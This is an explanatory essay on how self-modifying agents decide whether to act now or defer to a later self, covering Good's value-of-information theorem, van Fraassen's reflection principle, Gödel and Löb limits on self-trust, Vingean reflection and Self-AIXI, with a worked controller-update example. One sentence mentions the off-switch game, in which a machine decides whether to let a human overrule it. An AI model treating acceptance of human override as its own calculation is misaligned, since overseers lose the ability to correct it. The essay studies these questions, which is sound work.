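# Reflection principles, the value of information and the decision to defer in self-modifying agents

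## The choice between acting now and letting a later self decide

A self-modifying agent can change its own program, beliefs or rules of choice. It can often either act on what it knows now or learn more before choosing. To compare these options, it has to estimate how good its later choice will be. For this it needs a reflection principle, a rule for how far a reasoner may trust its own proofs or later beliefs. Philosophers of probability and mathematical logicians developed such rules separately. Artificial intelligence researchers took up both kinds of rule in the early 2010s, when they asked how a program could have good grounds for approving changes to itself.

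Suppose an agent can install an update to its own controller, the program that picks its actions. With probability 0.6 the update is an improvement worth +10, and with probability 0.4 it is faulty and worth −10. Leaving the controller alone is worth 0. Installing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, so an agent with only these two options should install. Suppose the agent can also run a test first, without reducing any of these payoffs, and the test always reveals which kind of update this is. If the agent runs the test and installs only a good update, it gains 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 6. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now, which in this case is 6 − 2 = 4.

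The value of 6 for waiting assumes that the later self, meaning the agent, changed or unchanged, that will make the future decision, always acts correctly on the test result. If it instead does so with probability p, whichever way the test comes out, and otherwise does the opposite, waiting is worth 0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10, or 10p − 4. At p = 0.6, waiting is worth 2, the same as installing without the test. For any lower p, the agent should install at once, even though the test is free and perfect. If the later self is so cautious that it leaves the controller alone whatever the test shows, waiting is worth 0, which is 2 less than installing at once.

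I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that costless evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) counts it among the cornerstones of decision theory. The cases with a low p don't contradict the theorem, because the agent that reads the test in those cases isn't rational.

### Postponing and handing over

The word "defer" covers two acts, either of which can happen without the other. An agent can postpone a decision, as when the controller waits for the test and then chooses. It can also let another agent decide, as when the controller sends the update to a human operator and abides by the answer.

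A self-modifying agent that waits for a test result may rewrite itself before the result arrives. The agent that reads the result is then, for practical purposes, a different one, so the line between a later self and another agent blurs. Here, a successor is any agent that the present one builds or becomes, including an unchanged copy of itself. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems in applying theories of rational choice to agents that are part of their environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals fixed over time.

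They still treat the two cases as different in degree, because an agent that builds a new agent more directly faces the problem of giving it the same goals. In the controller example, an agent that postpones the decision mainly has to ask whether its later self will read the test correctly. An agent that hands the decision to another agent also has to ask whether that agent agrees that a good update is worth +10 and a bad one −10.

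### Why the agent has to predict its later self

An agent needs a theory of its own future conduct because it cannot simply decide now to do the right thing tomorrow. Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and buttons. He can hold the entire game in his head, and because he is outside it, he never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot carry an exact model of it. She is also made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it, so events can change her and she can change herself. Her future self is therefore part of her environment and has no special status within it.

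Much of the standard theory describes an agent like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its formula evaluates today's action by taking a maximum over tomorrow's actions, then over the next day's, and so on to the end. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that this builds in the assumption that future versions of AIXI will maximise expected utility. The controller calculation relied on the same assumption. The 6 came from 0.6 × max(10, 0) + 0.4 × max(−10, 0), where each "max" stands for a later self that picks the better option.

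Fallenstein and Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, start instead from a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In this framework, the agent's state at each moment is a policy, a complete rule for responding to observations. The environment fixes the probability of each possible next policy, given all the earlier ones. The agent chooses only the first policy, and it has to convince itself that everything that happens in the world after that, including the changes to its own policy, will go well.

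Under this approach, the agent evaluates making no rewrite the same way it evaluates a radical rewrite. "Stay as I am and look at the test tomorrow" is an action whose consequences the agent must work out, even though it is the default.

An agent that knows its own program can predict what a crude later self will do by running the program in advance. If the controller installs the update exactly when a certain light turns green, the agent can work out that rule today. But an agent often waits because its later self will have thought longer or become better at thinking, and then simulation fails. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a further paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor in abstract terms.

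People routinely leave decisions they can't predict to a later self or a machine. The LessWrong page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers ran it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that it would play to win and play well. Demski and Garrabrant give the more everyday example of a driver who plans the route to a new city but not each footstep.

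Classical decision theory has trouble describing an agent that knows its later self will be rational but doesn't know what that self will do. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so an agent that knows its later self will be rational also knows exactly what that self will do.

### Two reflection principles

So the agent needs a general justification for relying on its later self without checking each conclusion first. The two candidates share a name but come from different subjects.

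The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the probabilistic reflection principle for degrees of belief. Given that an agent's later probability for a claim will be r, its present probability for the claim should be r. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a formal version that applies only to values of r that the agent thinks it has some chance of reaching, since the conditional probability is otherwise undefined. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) uses a gambler to explain a consequence of the principle, that his probability for an event today should be the average of the probabilities he might have later, weighted by how likely he is to end up with each. The controller example meets this condition. The agent expects that after the test it will be certain either that the update is good (with probability 0.6) or that it is bad (with probability 0.4), and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4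 × 0 equals its present probability of 0.6 that the update is good.

A reasoner's current probability for a claim can equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, even when it shouldn't trust its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and is very confident that its later self will have had time to compute the answer, but expects that later self to react insanely to it. Suppose the later self will believe the opposite of the answer. The average is still 0.5, because the later self is equally likely to give the claim a probability of 1 or 0. Van Fraassen's rule does detect the problem. It requires the reasoner to give the claim a probability of 1 on the condition that its later self will be certain of it, but this reasoner gives it a probability of about 0.

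The logical reflection principle for a formal theory is the rule that whatever the theory proves is true. The LessWrong post *AI reflection problem*, which followed a talk by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the 2011 Singularity Summit, describes how an AI could use such a principle to know that its own theorem proving works as it should. In the example, the test could instead be a search for proofs, where the later self looks for a proof that the update is an improvement and installs the update if it finds one. Today's agent doesn't know what the search will find. To value waiting at close to 6, it needs to know that if its later self proves the update good, the update is good.

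A probabilistic reasoner can follow van Fraassen's rule and still expect to be wrong sometimes, since a later probability of 0.9 allows for error one time in ten. The logical rule doesn't allow for any error, and it conflicts with a theorem.

### Theories, proofs and Gödel's second theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, specified exactly enough that a machine can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory that suffices for ordinary mathematics, are both formal theories.

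A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters to an agent because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A later self that reasoned in one could find a proof that the update is good and another that it is bad, and would install it or not depending on which proof it found first. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory must be consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

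Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so a theory with enough arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. One such claim is that no proof of 0 = 1 exists in the theory F. Logicians write this claim as Cons(F), meaning that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if F is a consistent formal theory that contains elementary arithmetic, then F does not prove Cons(F).

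The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the second theorem concerns what F can derive, and that mathematicians have good arguments for the consistency of many theories that use other means. The theorem therefore doesn't make the consistency of F unknowable, although people often read it that way. But an agent that reasons only in F can't use arguments from outside F.

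The logical reflection principle is stronger than Cons(F), and it cannot even be written as a single sentence, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own language. Logicians instead write it as a scheme with one instance for each statement A: if F proves A, then A. When A is 0 = 1, the instance is "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". F can refute 0 = 1, so if it could prove this instance, it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which is Cons(F). A consistent F therefore cannot prove every instance of the scheme, and Löb's theorem of 1955 shows which ones it can prove.

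### Too little self-belief and too much

In *Clarification of AI Reflection Problem*, a LessWrong post dated 10 December 2011 (GreaterWrong, 2011), Paul Christiano considers an agent A that can reason about itself, change itself and build new agents. He asks whether A believes the sentence "A's beliefs reflect reality".

If it does not, A loses its reason to make copies of itself or improve its own reasoning, because more copies and more hours of thought may do more harm than good when its beliefs don't track reality. A is then the agent with a low p, which turns down the free test. Its position is worse than the arithmetic suggests, because the 0.6 probability that favors installing now is also one of its beliefs.

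Suppose instead that A does believe that everything it believes is true. Christiano's test case is the sentence Q, "A does not believe Q". A can reason that if it believed Q, then Q would be true, and so it would not believe Q. A therefore concludes that it does not believe Q. But that conclusion is Q itself, so A now believes Q, which makes Q false. A has arrived at a false belief by assuming that all its beliefs are true.

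Christiano suspected that people avoid these difficulties because they place confidence in statements they cannot prove and can withdraw it later, and he hoped for a theory of reflective belief that works the same way. He also warned that moving from proofs to probabilities only replaces the old difficulties with subtler ones, since an agent cannot consistently think itself well calibrated on every question either. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same dilemma in choosing actions. An agent with too strong a principle for reasoning about its successors may approve changes that are obviously bad, while an agent with too weak a principle cannot approve changes that are obviously good. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent, but they put tasks off forever.

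Fallenstein and Soares expect many of the same problems to arise for agents that don't run on formal proofs. They concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but defend it as a natural one for reasoning about the source code of a later version. Recent work on self-improving systems still encounters these limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no universal procedure can certify improvements, and connects this to Rice's theorem, by which no general algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system cannot fully certify its successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited time.

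Both papers rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but the agent with the update needs only good reason to think that its later self is more than 60% likely to act correctly on the test in this one decision.

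## Why free information is worth having, and what the proof assumes

Good's proof is a three-page note answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out the chance that the horse Eclipse will win from the jockey's name alone, or from everything she knows about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the better-informed one. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's answer step by step. A rational bettor prefers the better-informed probability because, before she looks at the extra evidence, she expects to do at least as well with it as without it.

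### The proof

The agent's possible acts are A₁, A₂ and so on, the possible states of the world are H₁, H₂ and so on, and the possible findings are E₁, E₂ and so on. The utility of act Aⱼ in state Hᵢ is uᵢⱼ. maxⱼ is the largest value over the acts, Σᵢ is the sum over the states, and Σₖ is the sum over the findings.

1. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility, so Now = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.
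2. After finding Eₖ it does the same with its new probabilities, which gives maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.
3. Before looking, it weights each of these values by the chance of the finding, so Wait = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.
4. P(Eₖ) is the same for every act, so it can move inside the maximum, where P(Eₖ) × P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) is the probability of Hᵢ and Eₖ together. Write g(j, k) for Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) uᵢⱼ, the share of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from the cases with finding Eₖ. Then Wait = Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k).
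5. Exactly one finding will turn up, so an act's shares add up to its whole expected utility, and Now = maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).
6. Take the act that is best now. For each finding, some act has a share at least as large as this one's. Adding up over the findings gives Wait ≥ Now.

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent finds. For the controller with the perfect test, the shares are:

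| | Test shows a good update | Test shows a faulty update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each column | 6 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that acts now has to pick a whole row, while an agent that waits can pick the better entry in each column. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing between one tax regime for the entire country and the best regime for each state. If the government only cares about total income, the state-by-state scheme can't do worse.

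### The premises

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the same proof and then asks what it takes for granted. With a few additions from later writers, the premises are these:

- Looking is free, so the same acts with the same payoffs are still available afterwards.
- Neither looking nor acting makes any difference to which state holds.
- The findings form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will turn up and the agent will learn which.
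- The later self conditionalises: its new probability for each state is the present self's P(Hᵢ | Eₖ).
- The later self picks the act with the highest expected utility, using the present self's utilities.
- The present self is certain that its later self will do both of these things.

The last premise is easy to miss because it has no symbol of its own. It enters in line 3, where the present self uses "max" in a formula for a choice that will be made later, perhaps by a different agent.

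### When the test is at fault

The simplest way for the result to fail is for information to have a cost. The controller's test is worth 4, so the agent should run it only if it costs 4 or less. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* works out the policy for repeated rounds of reflection on one's values, where each round costs the same and brings less than the one before. The agent should continue as long as the next round's expected gain covers its cost. Gathering information can also be costly because of how other people respond to it. As the same paper notes, Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that these responses can reduce welfare.

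Skyrms illustrates the second premise with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. A controller test that runs a faulty update on live equipment has the same defect, because the test itself can cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

The theorem fails more subtly when the agent's act is evidence about the state without causing it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has set out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose the agent is first offered a free look inside. Whatever it sees, it will then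 want both boxes, and learning that it will take both suggests that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms concludes that an evidential agent will turn down the look. He also shows that the theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects.

This matters for self-modifying agents because some current designs are evidential. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about similar agents, and Good's theorem does not guarantee in general that it will want free information.

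Ahmed and Salow attack the partition premise with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point to any of 60 positions, and someone who glances at it can place the hand to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and if it points at 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These findings overlap, and she can't tell which one she has received. Suppose she can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking, she gives each a chance of one half and buys neither. After looking, two of the three positions left open are always even if the true one is odd, and odd if it is even, so she gives the losing bet a chance of two thirds and buys it. She can foresee this certain loss of 60 cents, so she should refuse to look.

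The trap works only if, of the three positions, she gives each of the two wrong ones a probability above 0.25. If a glance left her 80% sure of the true position, she would do well to look. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that similar failures follow from two plausible views: that evidence can include facts about the external world, and that rational agents conditionalise. A program is in a better position than the person at the clock because it can store the test result as an exact string of bits, and different strings exclude one another, provided it reads its own memory without error.

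Good's agent also has to maximise expected utility, a standard some people reject. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences. Ahmed and Salow show that people who do should turn down a free hint about the draw in at least one of the two choices, because any hint would leave them willing to take the option they now reject. Bradley and Steele (2015) examine a related conflict in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, for agents who don't assign exact probabilities.

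### When the later self is at fault

Skyrms gives two examples of a later self that misuses a good finding. In one, a prisoner believes her captor is about to put a worm into her brain that will make her update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. In the other, a compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. In the controller example, either later self would install the update exactly when it is faulty.

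Even the rational agents Good was talking about may doubt their later selves, as Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information*. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second flip of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can stay out, make a bet that wins or loses $1, or make a wild bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first flip, no bet has a positive expected value. If she sees the first flip land heads, she should give the second a 2/3 probability of landing heads too, which makes the $1 bet on heads worth 1/3 of a dollar. But she suspects that with probability ε she will overreact and make the wild bet, which she now expects would lose $2 on average. Looking is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, so she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7.

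Ann's doubt is enough to make the free information not worth having, even if she never overreacts. Neth thinks such doubt is reasonable, because people know they are prone to fallacies and any physical reasoner, including an AI, can malfunction. An agent that assigned zero probability to its own future errors could never raise that probability by conditionalising.

The later self may also want different things. Suppose the controller's next version will have developed a taste for novelty and will install anything. Waiting for that version is worth 2, so the free test adds nothing. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* excludes such foreseeable drift by requiring that the agent's present valuation of an act equal the average of the valuations it expects to hold after reflection. If that holds, and the agent thinks reflection might reveal a difference it hasn't noticed, then pausing to reflect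 has a strictly positive expected value. The requirement is also a form of trust, in this case in the later self's values. According to Neth, Good found in 1974 that his argument doesn't extend to whether somebody else should learn more before deciding.

### What trust has to supply

Suppose the controller's later self reads the test backwards with probability e. It then acts correctly on the test with probability p = 1 − e, so the value of waiting is 10p − 4 = 6 − 10e. Waiting beats installing at once only if e is below 0.4.

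Errors in the test can do much less harm than errors the later self makes in reading it. Suppose the test gives the wrong result with probability e, and the later self knows this and reasons correctly. When e is at most 0.4, the later self does best to follow the test, and waiting is again worth 6 − 10e. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it ignores the test and installs the update, which is worth 2. Above 0.6, it does the reverse of what the test indicates, and the value rises back to 6 when the test is always wrong. Good's theorem applies throughout, so the value never drops below 2. If the later self instead misreads the test with probability e and doesn't know it, it can't correct for the errors, and the value of waiting keeps falling below 2, reaching −4 when e is 1.

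The payoffs determine how much error the agent can accept. Compared with installing at once, waiting gains 4 if the later self reads the test correctly and loses 6 if it reads the test backwards. The break-even error rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 4/10. For Ann the gain is 1/3 and the loss is 2, so her break-even rate is 1/7. If a correct reading would gain 1 and a wrong one would lose 99, the later self would have to err less than one time in a hundred for waiting to be the better choice.

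The later self can respond to the test in four fixed ways. It can install only good updates (worth 6), install everything (2), install nothing (0) or install only faulty updates (−4). If the agent knows nothing about how its later self will choose, it can count on only the lowest value, −4, and a more accurate test doesn't raise it. Treating the later self as a fair coin toss gives 1, which is less than the 2 from installing everything. The agent therefore needs trust in its later self to get from −4 to 6, a difference of 10, although the information adds only 4 to what the agent could get without it. The off-switch game, in which a machine decides whether to let a human overrule it, also depends on how often the human decides wrongly.

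### Replacing the maximum with a forecast

AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as believing that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. An agent that believes this has no reason to doubt that its later choices will be optimal.

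An embedded agent, one that is part of its environment, has to put a forecast where the maximum was. Write π(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the present self's probability that its later self will take act Aⱼ after finding Eₖ. If that choice reveals nothing further about the state, then

Wait = Σₖ P(Eₖ) Σⱼ π(Aⱼ | Eₖ) Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

The formula differs from line 3 of the proof only in that it averages over acts instead of taking the best one. An average can't exceed the maximum, and it equals the maximum only if the later self is certain to choose a best act. With the controller's numbers, the formula gives 6 − 10e.

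Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, uses a forecast of this kind. As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy, and it optimises only its next action. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), the agent bases its forecast on a weighted mixture of candidate policies, giving more weight to those that predict its own actions well. People seem to plan in a similar way, according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

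Suppose the controller thinks it is equally likely to be careful, misreading one test in ten, or careless, misreading eight in ten. Its overall error rate is 0.45, so waiting is worth 1.5 and it installs at once. If it had read one earlier test correctly, the odds that it is careful would be 9 to 2, its estimate of e would fall to about 0.23, and waiting would be worth about 3.7. But an agent that never waits never gets this evidence, so it can't correct its estimate unless it can practice on tests with little at stake.

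*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* reports that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under suitable assumptions, but still has to explore enough. According to Wyeth and Hutter, one of those assumptions is that an optimal policy is among the candidates. They also say it isn't clear how reflective AIXI, a close relative of Self-AIXI, treats recursive self-improvement, because that agent has unlimited computing power. It therefore has little reason to wait for a smarter version of itself.

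### Learning by thinking

An agent can also learn without observing anything. The controller might analyse the update's source code overnight and change its probability that the update is good. Good called a probability that changes through thought alone a "dynamic probability". There may be no list of possible findings in such a case, so the proof above doesn't apply as it stands.

Skyrms shows that the theorem can replace the list of findings with a much weaker assumption, the probabilistic reflection principle. Under this principle, the present self's probability today is the average of the probabilities it may have tomorrow. If the update is good with probability x, installing it is worth 20x − 10 and leaving it alone is worth 0. The value of the better act is then 0 until x reaches 0.5, after which it rises in a straight line. This curve never lies above a straight line drawn between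 two of its points, so the average of tomorrow's values is at least the value at today's probability.

Suppose the night's analysis will move the controller's probability from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. At 0.9, installing is worth 8. At 0.3, the agent leaves the controller alone and gets 0. The average is 4, compared with 2 for installing without the analysis, so the analysis is worth 2. If the analysis could only move the probability to 0.7 or 0.5, the average would be (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and the analysis would be worth nothing, because installing would be at least as good as leaving the controller alone either way. Frank Ramsey drew such a curve in the 1920s, in a manuscript note later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

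Because real thinking takes time, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of when a program should stop thinking. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss from delay. If waiting a night loses the controller 0.5, the analysis has a net value of 1.5, and if waiting loses more than 2, the agent should install at once.

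Even when thinking is free, an agent may never reach a decision. In one of Skyrms's examples, a demon who is good at predicting choices puts money in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent not to take. An agent that leans toward box B concludes that the money is in A, so it starts to lean toward A, which suggests that the money is in B. Good's theorem compares acting now with one round of learning that ends in a choice, and Skyrms warns against applying it repeatedly to justify a policy of always accepting more free information. He recommends judging a way of deliberating as a whole, including the expected loss from never reaching a decision. One of his remedies is a time limit with a default choice.

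### Why the agent can't run its later self in advance

If the later self's advantage is a night of extra thought, the agent can't find e by simulating that self, because a full simulation takes the same night of thinking. When the simulation ends, the present self has the conclusion and can act on it without waiting. Skyrms, who writes "If you know where you're going, you're already there," derives the point from the reflection principle. An agent that is certain its final probability will be 0.9 must already have a probability of 0.9.

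The agent might instead be able to bypass its later self's judgment. Ahmed and Salow offer a replacement for Good's theorem that suggests how. They advise an agent to make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, even if it never learns the answer. The controller could wire its installer to the test, so that a good result triggers the installation. This plan is worth 6 and requires the controller to trust only the wiring.

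The difficulty, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, is that choosing a reaction to every possible observation is a much larger problem than choosing one act, and this scheme gives that problem to the smaller, earlier self. If a test report contained 20 yes-or-no answers, there would be 2²⁰ possible reports, or about a million. The present self would have to choose a reaction to each of them in advance, although its later self will see only one.

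So the agent has to judge its later self's choices without being able to predict each one. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent can use general evidence, such as how its later self searches for an answer, what that self values and how often it has been right. If the controller has read 45 of 50 similar tests correctly, it can estimate e at about 0.1 and the value of waiting at about 5, without knowing whether its later self will install the update.

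## When to trust one's later degrees of belief

A night of analysis was worth 2 to the controller because the present self took the probability it would have in the morning at face value. Van Fraassen's reflection principle of 1984 is a general licence for doing this. Write P(A) for the agent's present probability for a claim A, and L(A) for its later self's probability for A, whatever that turns out to be. For every value r that the agent thinks L(A) may take, the principle requires

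P(A | L(A) = r) = r.

The averaging form follows in one step. L(A) will take exactly one of its possible values, so P(A) is the sum, over those values, of P(L(A) = r) × P(A | L(A) = r). Replacing the last factor with r gives

P(A) = Σᵣ r × P(L(A) = r).

The agent needs the first form to work out what waiting is worth. Suppose the controller still expects to end up at 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chances, but thinks the night's analysis will produce only noise, so the update is good with probability 0.6 either way. The average of its later probabilities is still 0.6. But the later self will install an update worth 2 half the time and do nothing the other half, so waiting is worth 1. That is less than the 2 from installing at once and the 4 that the later self's own probabilities would give.

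This can't happen if the first form holds for all the later self's opinions taken together. If the present self supposes that the later self will have a certain set of opinions, it adopts the same set under that supposition, so it ranks the acts as the later self will. The act the later self picks is then also best by the present self's standards, so no act chosen today can do better on average.

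### The argument from sure loss

Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair one by one, although together they guarantee it a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets in general form. For the controller that expects only noise, and a stake of $100, they pay the agent as follows:

| | Later probability 0.9, update good | Later probability 0.9, update faulty | Later probability 0.3 |
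|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, made today | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Bet 2, made today | +15 | +15 | −15 |
| Bet 3, made tomorrow if the later probability is 0.9 | +10 | −90 | 0 |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −15 |

Today the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the update being good, even supposing that it will later give 0.9, so it considers Bet 1 fair. Bet 2 is an even bet on which probability it will end up with. If it does give 0.9 tomorrow, it will consider Bet 3 fair as well. The agent loses $15 in total whatever happens, and the bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks. In general, the loss is the stake, times the chance of ending up at r, times the gap between r and the probability the agent now gives A on the supposition that it will end up at r.

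In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the principle on betting. He turned to a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and updates the forecast overnight by fixed procedures. Someone who studies the procedures finds that every possible set of overnight data leads to a morning forecast below 20%. This reveals a flaw in how the forecaster works, without any appeal to bets. Van Fraassen concluded that a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to have.

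He derived the 1984 principle from this apparently weaker one. The derivation uses a quantity that equals 0 unless the later probability for A is r. If that probability is r, the quantity equals 1 − r when A is true and −r when A is false. Whatever happens, the later self will estimate this quantity at 0. The present self must therefore also estimate it at 0, which it does only if P(A | L(A) = r) = r. The derivation assumes that the later self will know its own probability for A.

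### Sirens, drugs and forgotten dinners

Ulysses believes that steering toward the rocks would be a disaster. He also expects that when he hears the Sirens, he will believe that steering toward them leads to peace and happiness. If he followed the reflection principle, he would have to give that future belief weight now.

Briggs collects more cases of this kind from the literature. In one by David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the reflection principle, someone who is certain that they will take LSQ should already be 99% confident that they can fly. In a case by William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this dinner and remember only that she eats spaghetti one evening in ten. Under the principle, she should lower her probability that she is having spaghetti this evening to 10% while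 she is eating it.

Frank Arntzenius's case is the most troubling one for a program. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. He is now on the mountain path and can see where he is, but he knows that on arrival he will assign a probability of only 1/2 to having come by the mountains. He would have the same memories either way, so he will be unable to rely on them even though no one will have altered them.

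Van Fraassen replies that if the drug or the song leaves a person unable to form considered opinions, what he says in that state doesn't express his opinions, so the principle doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply to a time when he will be dead. If he will still be able to think, he should, van Fraassen says, commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for five years. The scientist should answer that, having been warned, he will take care not to change his mind that way.

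Neither part helps a self-modifying agent much. The agent needed a principle for deciding which later states contain opinions worth counting, and the first part leaves that decision to the agent. The second part depends on the agent's control over its later conduct. The embedded agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe picks only its first policy, so a commitment affects its later conduct only if the commitment is built into that policy and survives later rewrites.

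### Self-doubt is not incoherence

Briggs accepts the counterexamples and asks what the Dutch book then proves. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because those beliefs can't both be true. But someone who believes that she holds two contradictory beliefs may well be right, and may have good evidence for it. Briggs calls this second kind of belief self-doubt.

The bets in the table exploit the agent's doubt about its later self. The first two alone can make money, since they pay $75 if the later probability is 0.9 and the update is faulty. The third bet turns them into a sure loss, and the agent will accept it only because its later self will have confidence that its present self considers baseless. An agent that breaks the reflection principle is therefore predicting that it will make a mistake, and breaking the principle is reasonable if that prediction is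 reasonable.

Briggs replaces the principle with a qualified one. It holds for an agent that is certain of two things: that it will update by conditionalising, and that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. Few agents are certain of either, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

P(A | L(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects a later probability of r to exceed what its evidence would support. Patrick Maher's example of the magician Persi shows how to compute it. Persi will report the result of a fair coin toss, and he is so persuasive that his listener will become certain of whatever he says. She is now 90% sure that he will know the result, and she thinks he will guess if he doesn't. Her probability that the report will be right is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so Dᵣ is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for r = 1. Her current probability for heads, conditional on her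 becoming certain of heads, should be 0.95.

The formula follows from the probability calculus alone and rules nothing out, but the agent can use it to calculate how self-doubt affects the value of waiting. Suppose the controller expects the night's analysis to overshoot by D in both directions, so that the update is good with probability 0.9 − D when the later self gives it 0.9, and with probability 0.3 + D when the later self gives it 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × [20 × (0.9 − D) − 10], or 4 − 10D, which is better than installing at once as long as D is below 0.2. The reflection principle requires D to be exactly 0, which is much stricter than this decision needs.

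### Lost information and lost time

Forgetting is a different problem from bad reasoning, because a forgetful later self may still draw the right conclusions from what it has left. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes an expert, whose opinions one adopts as they stand, from a guru, whose opinions one adopts after adding what one knows and the guru doesn't. If he has secretly seeded the clouds and the forecaster gives rain 5%, he should ask what she would say if she knew about the seeding. Treated as a guru, the later self obeys

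P(A | L = ρ) = ρ(A | X),

where L = ρ means that the later self's opinions as a whole are ρ, and X is what the agent knows now and will have lost by then. The spaghetti eater passes easily. Her later self, if told what she can see on her plate, would agree that she had spaghetti.

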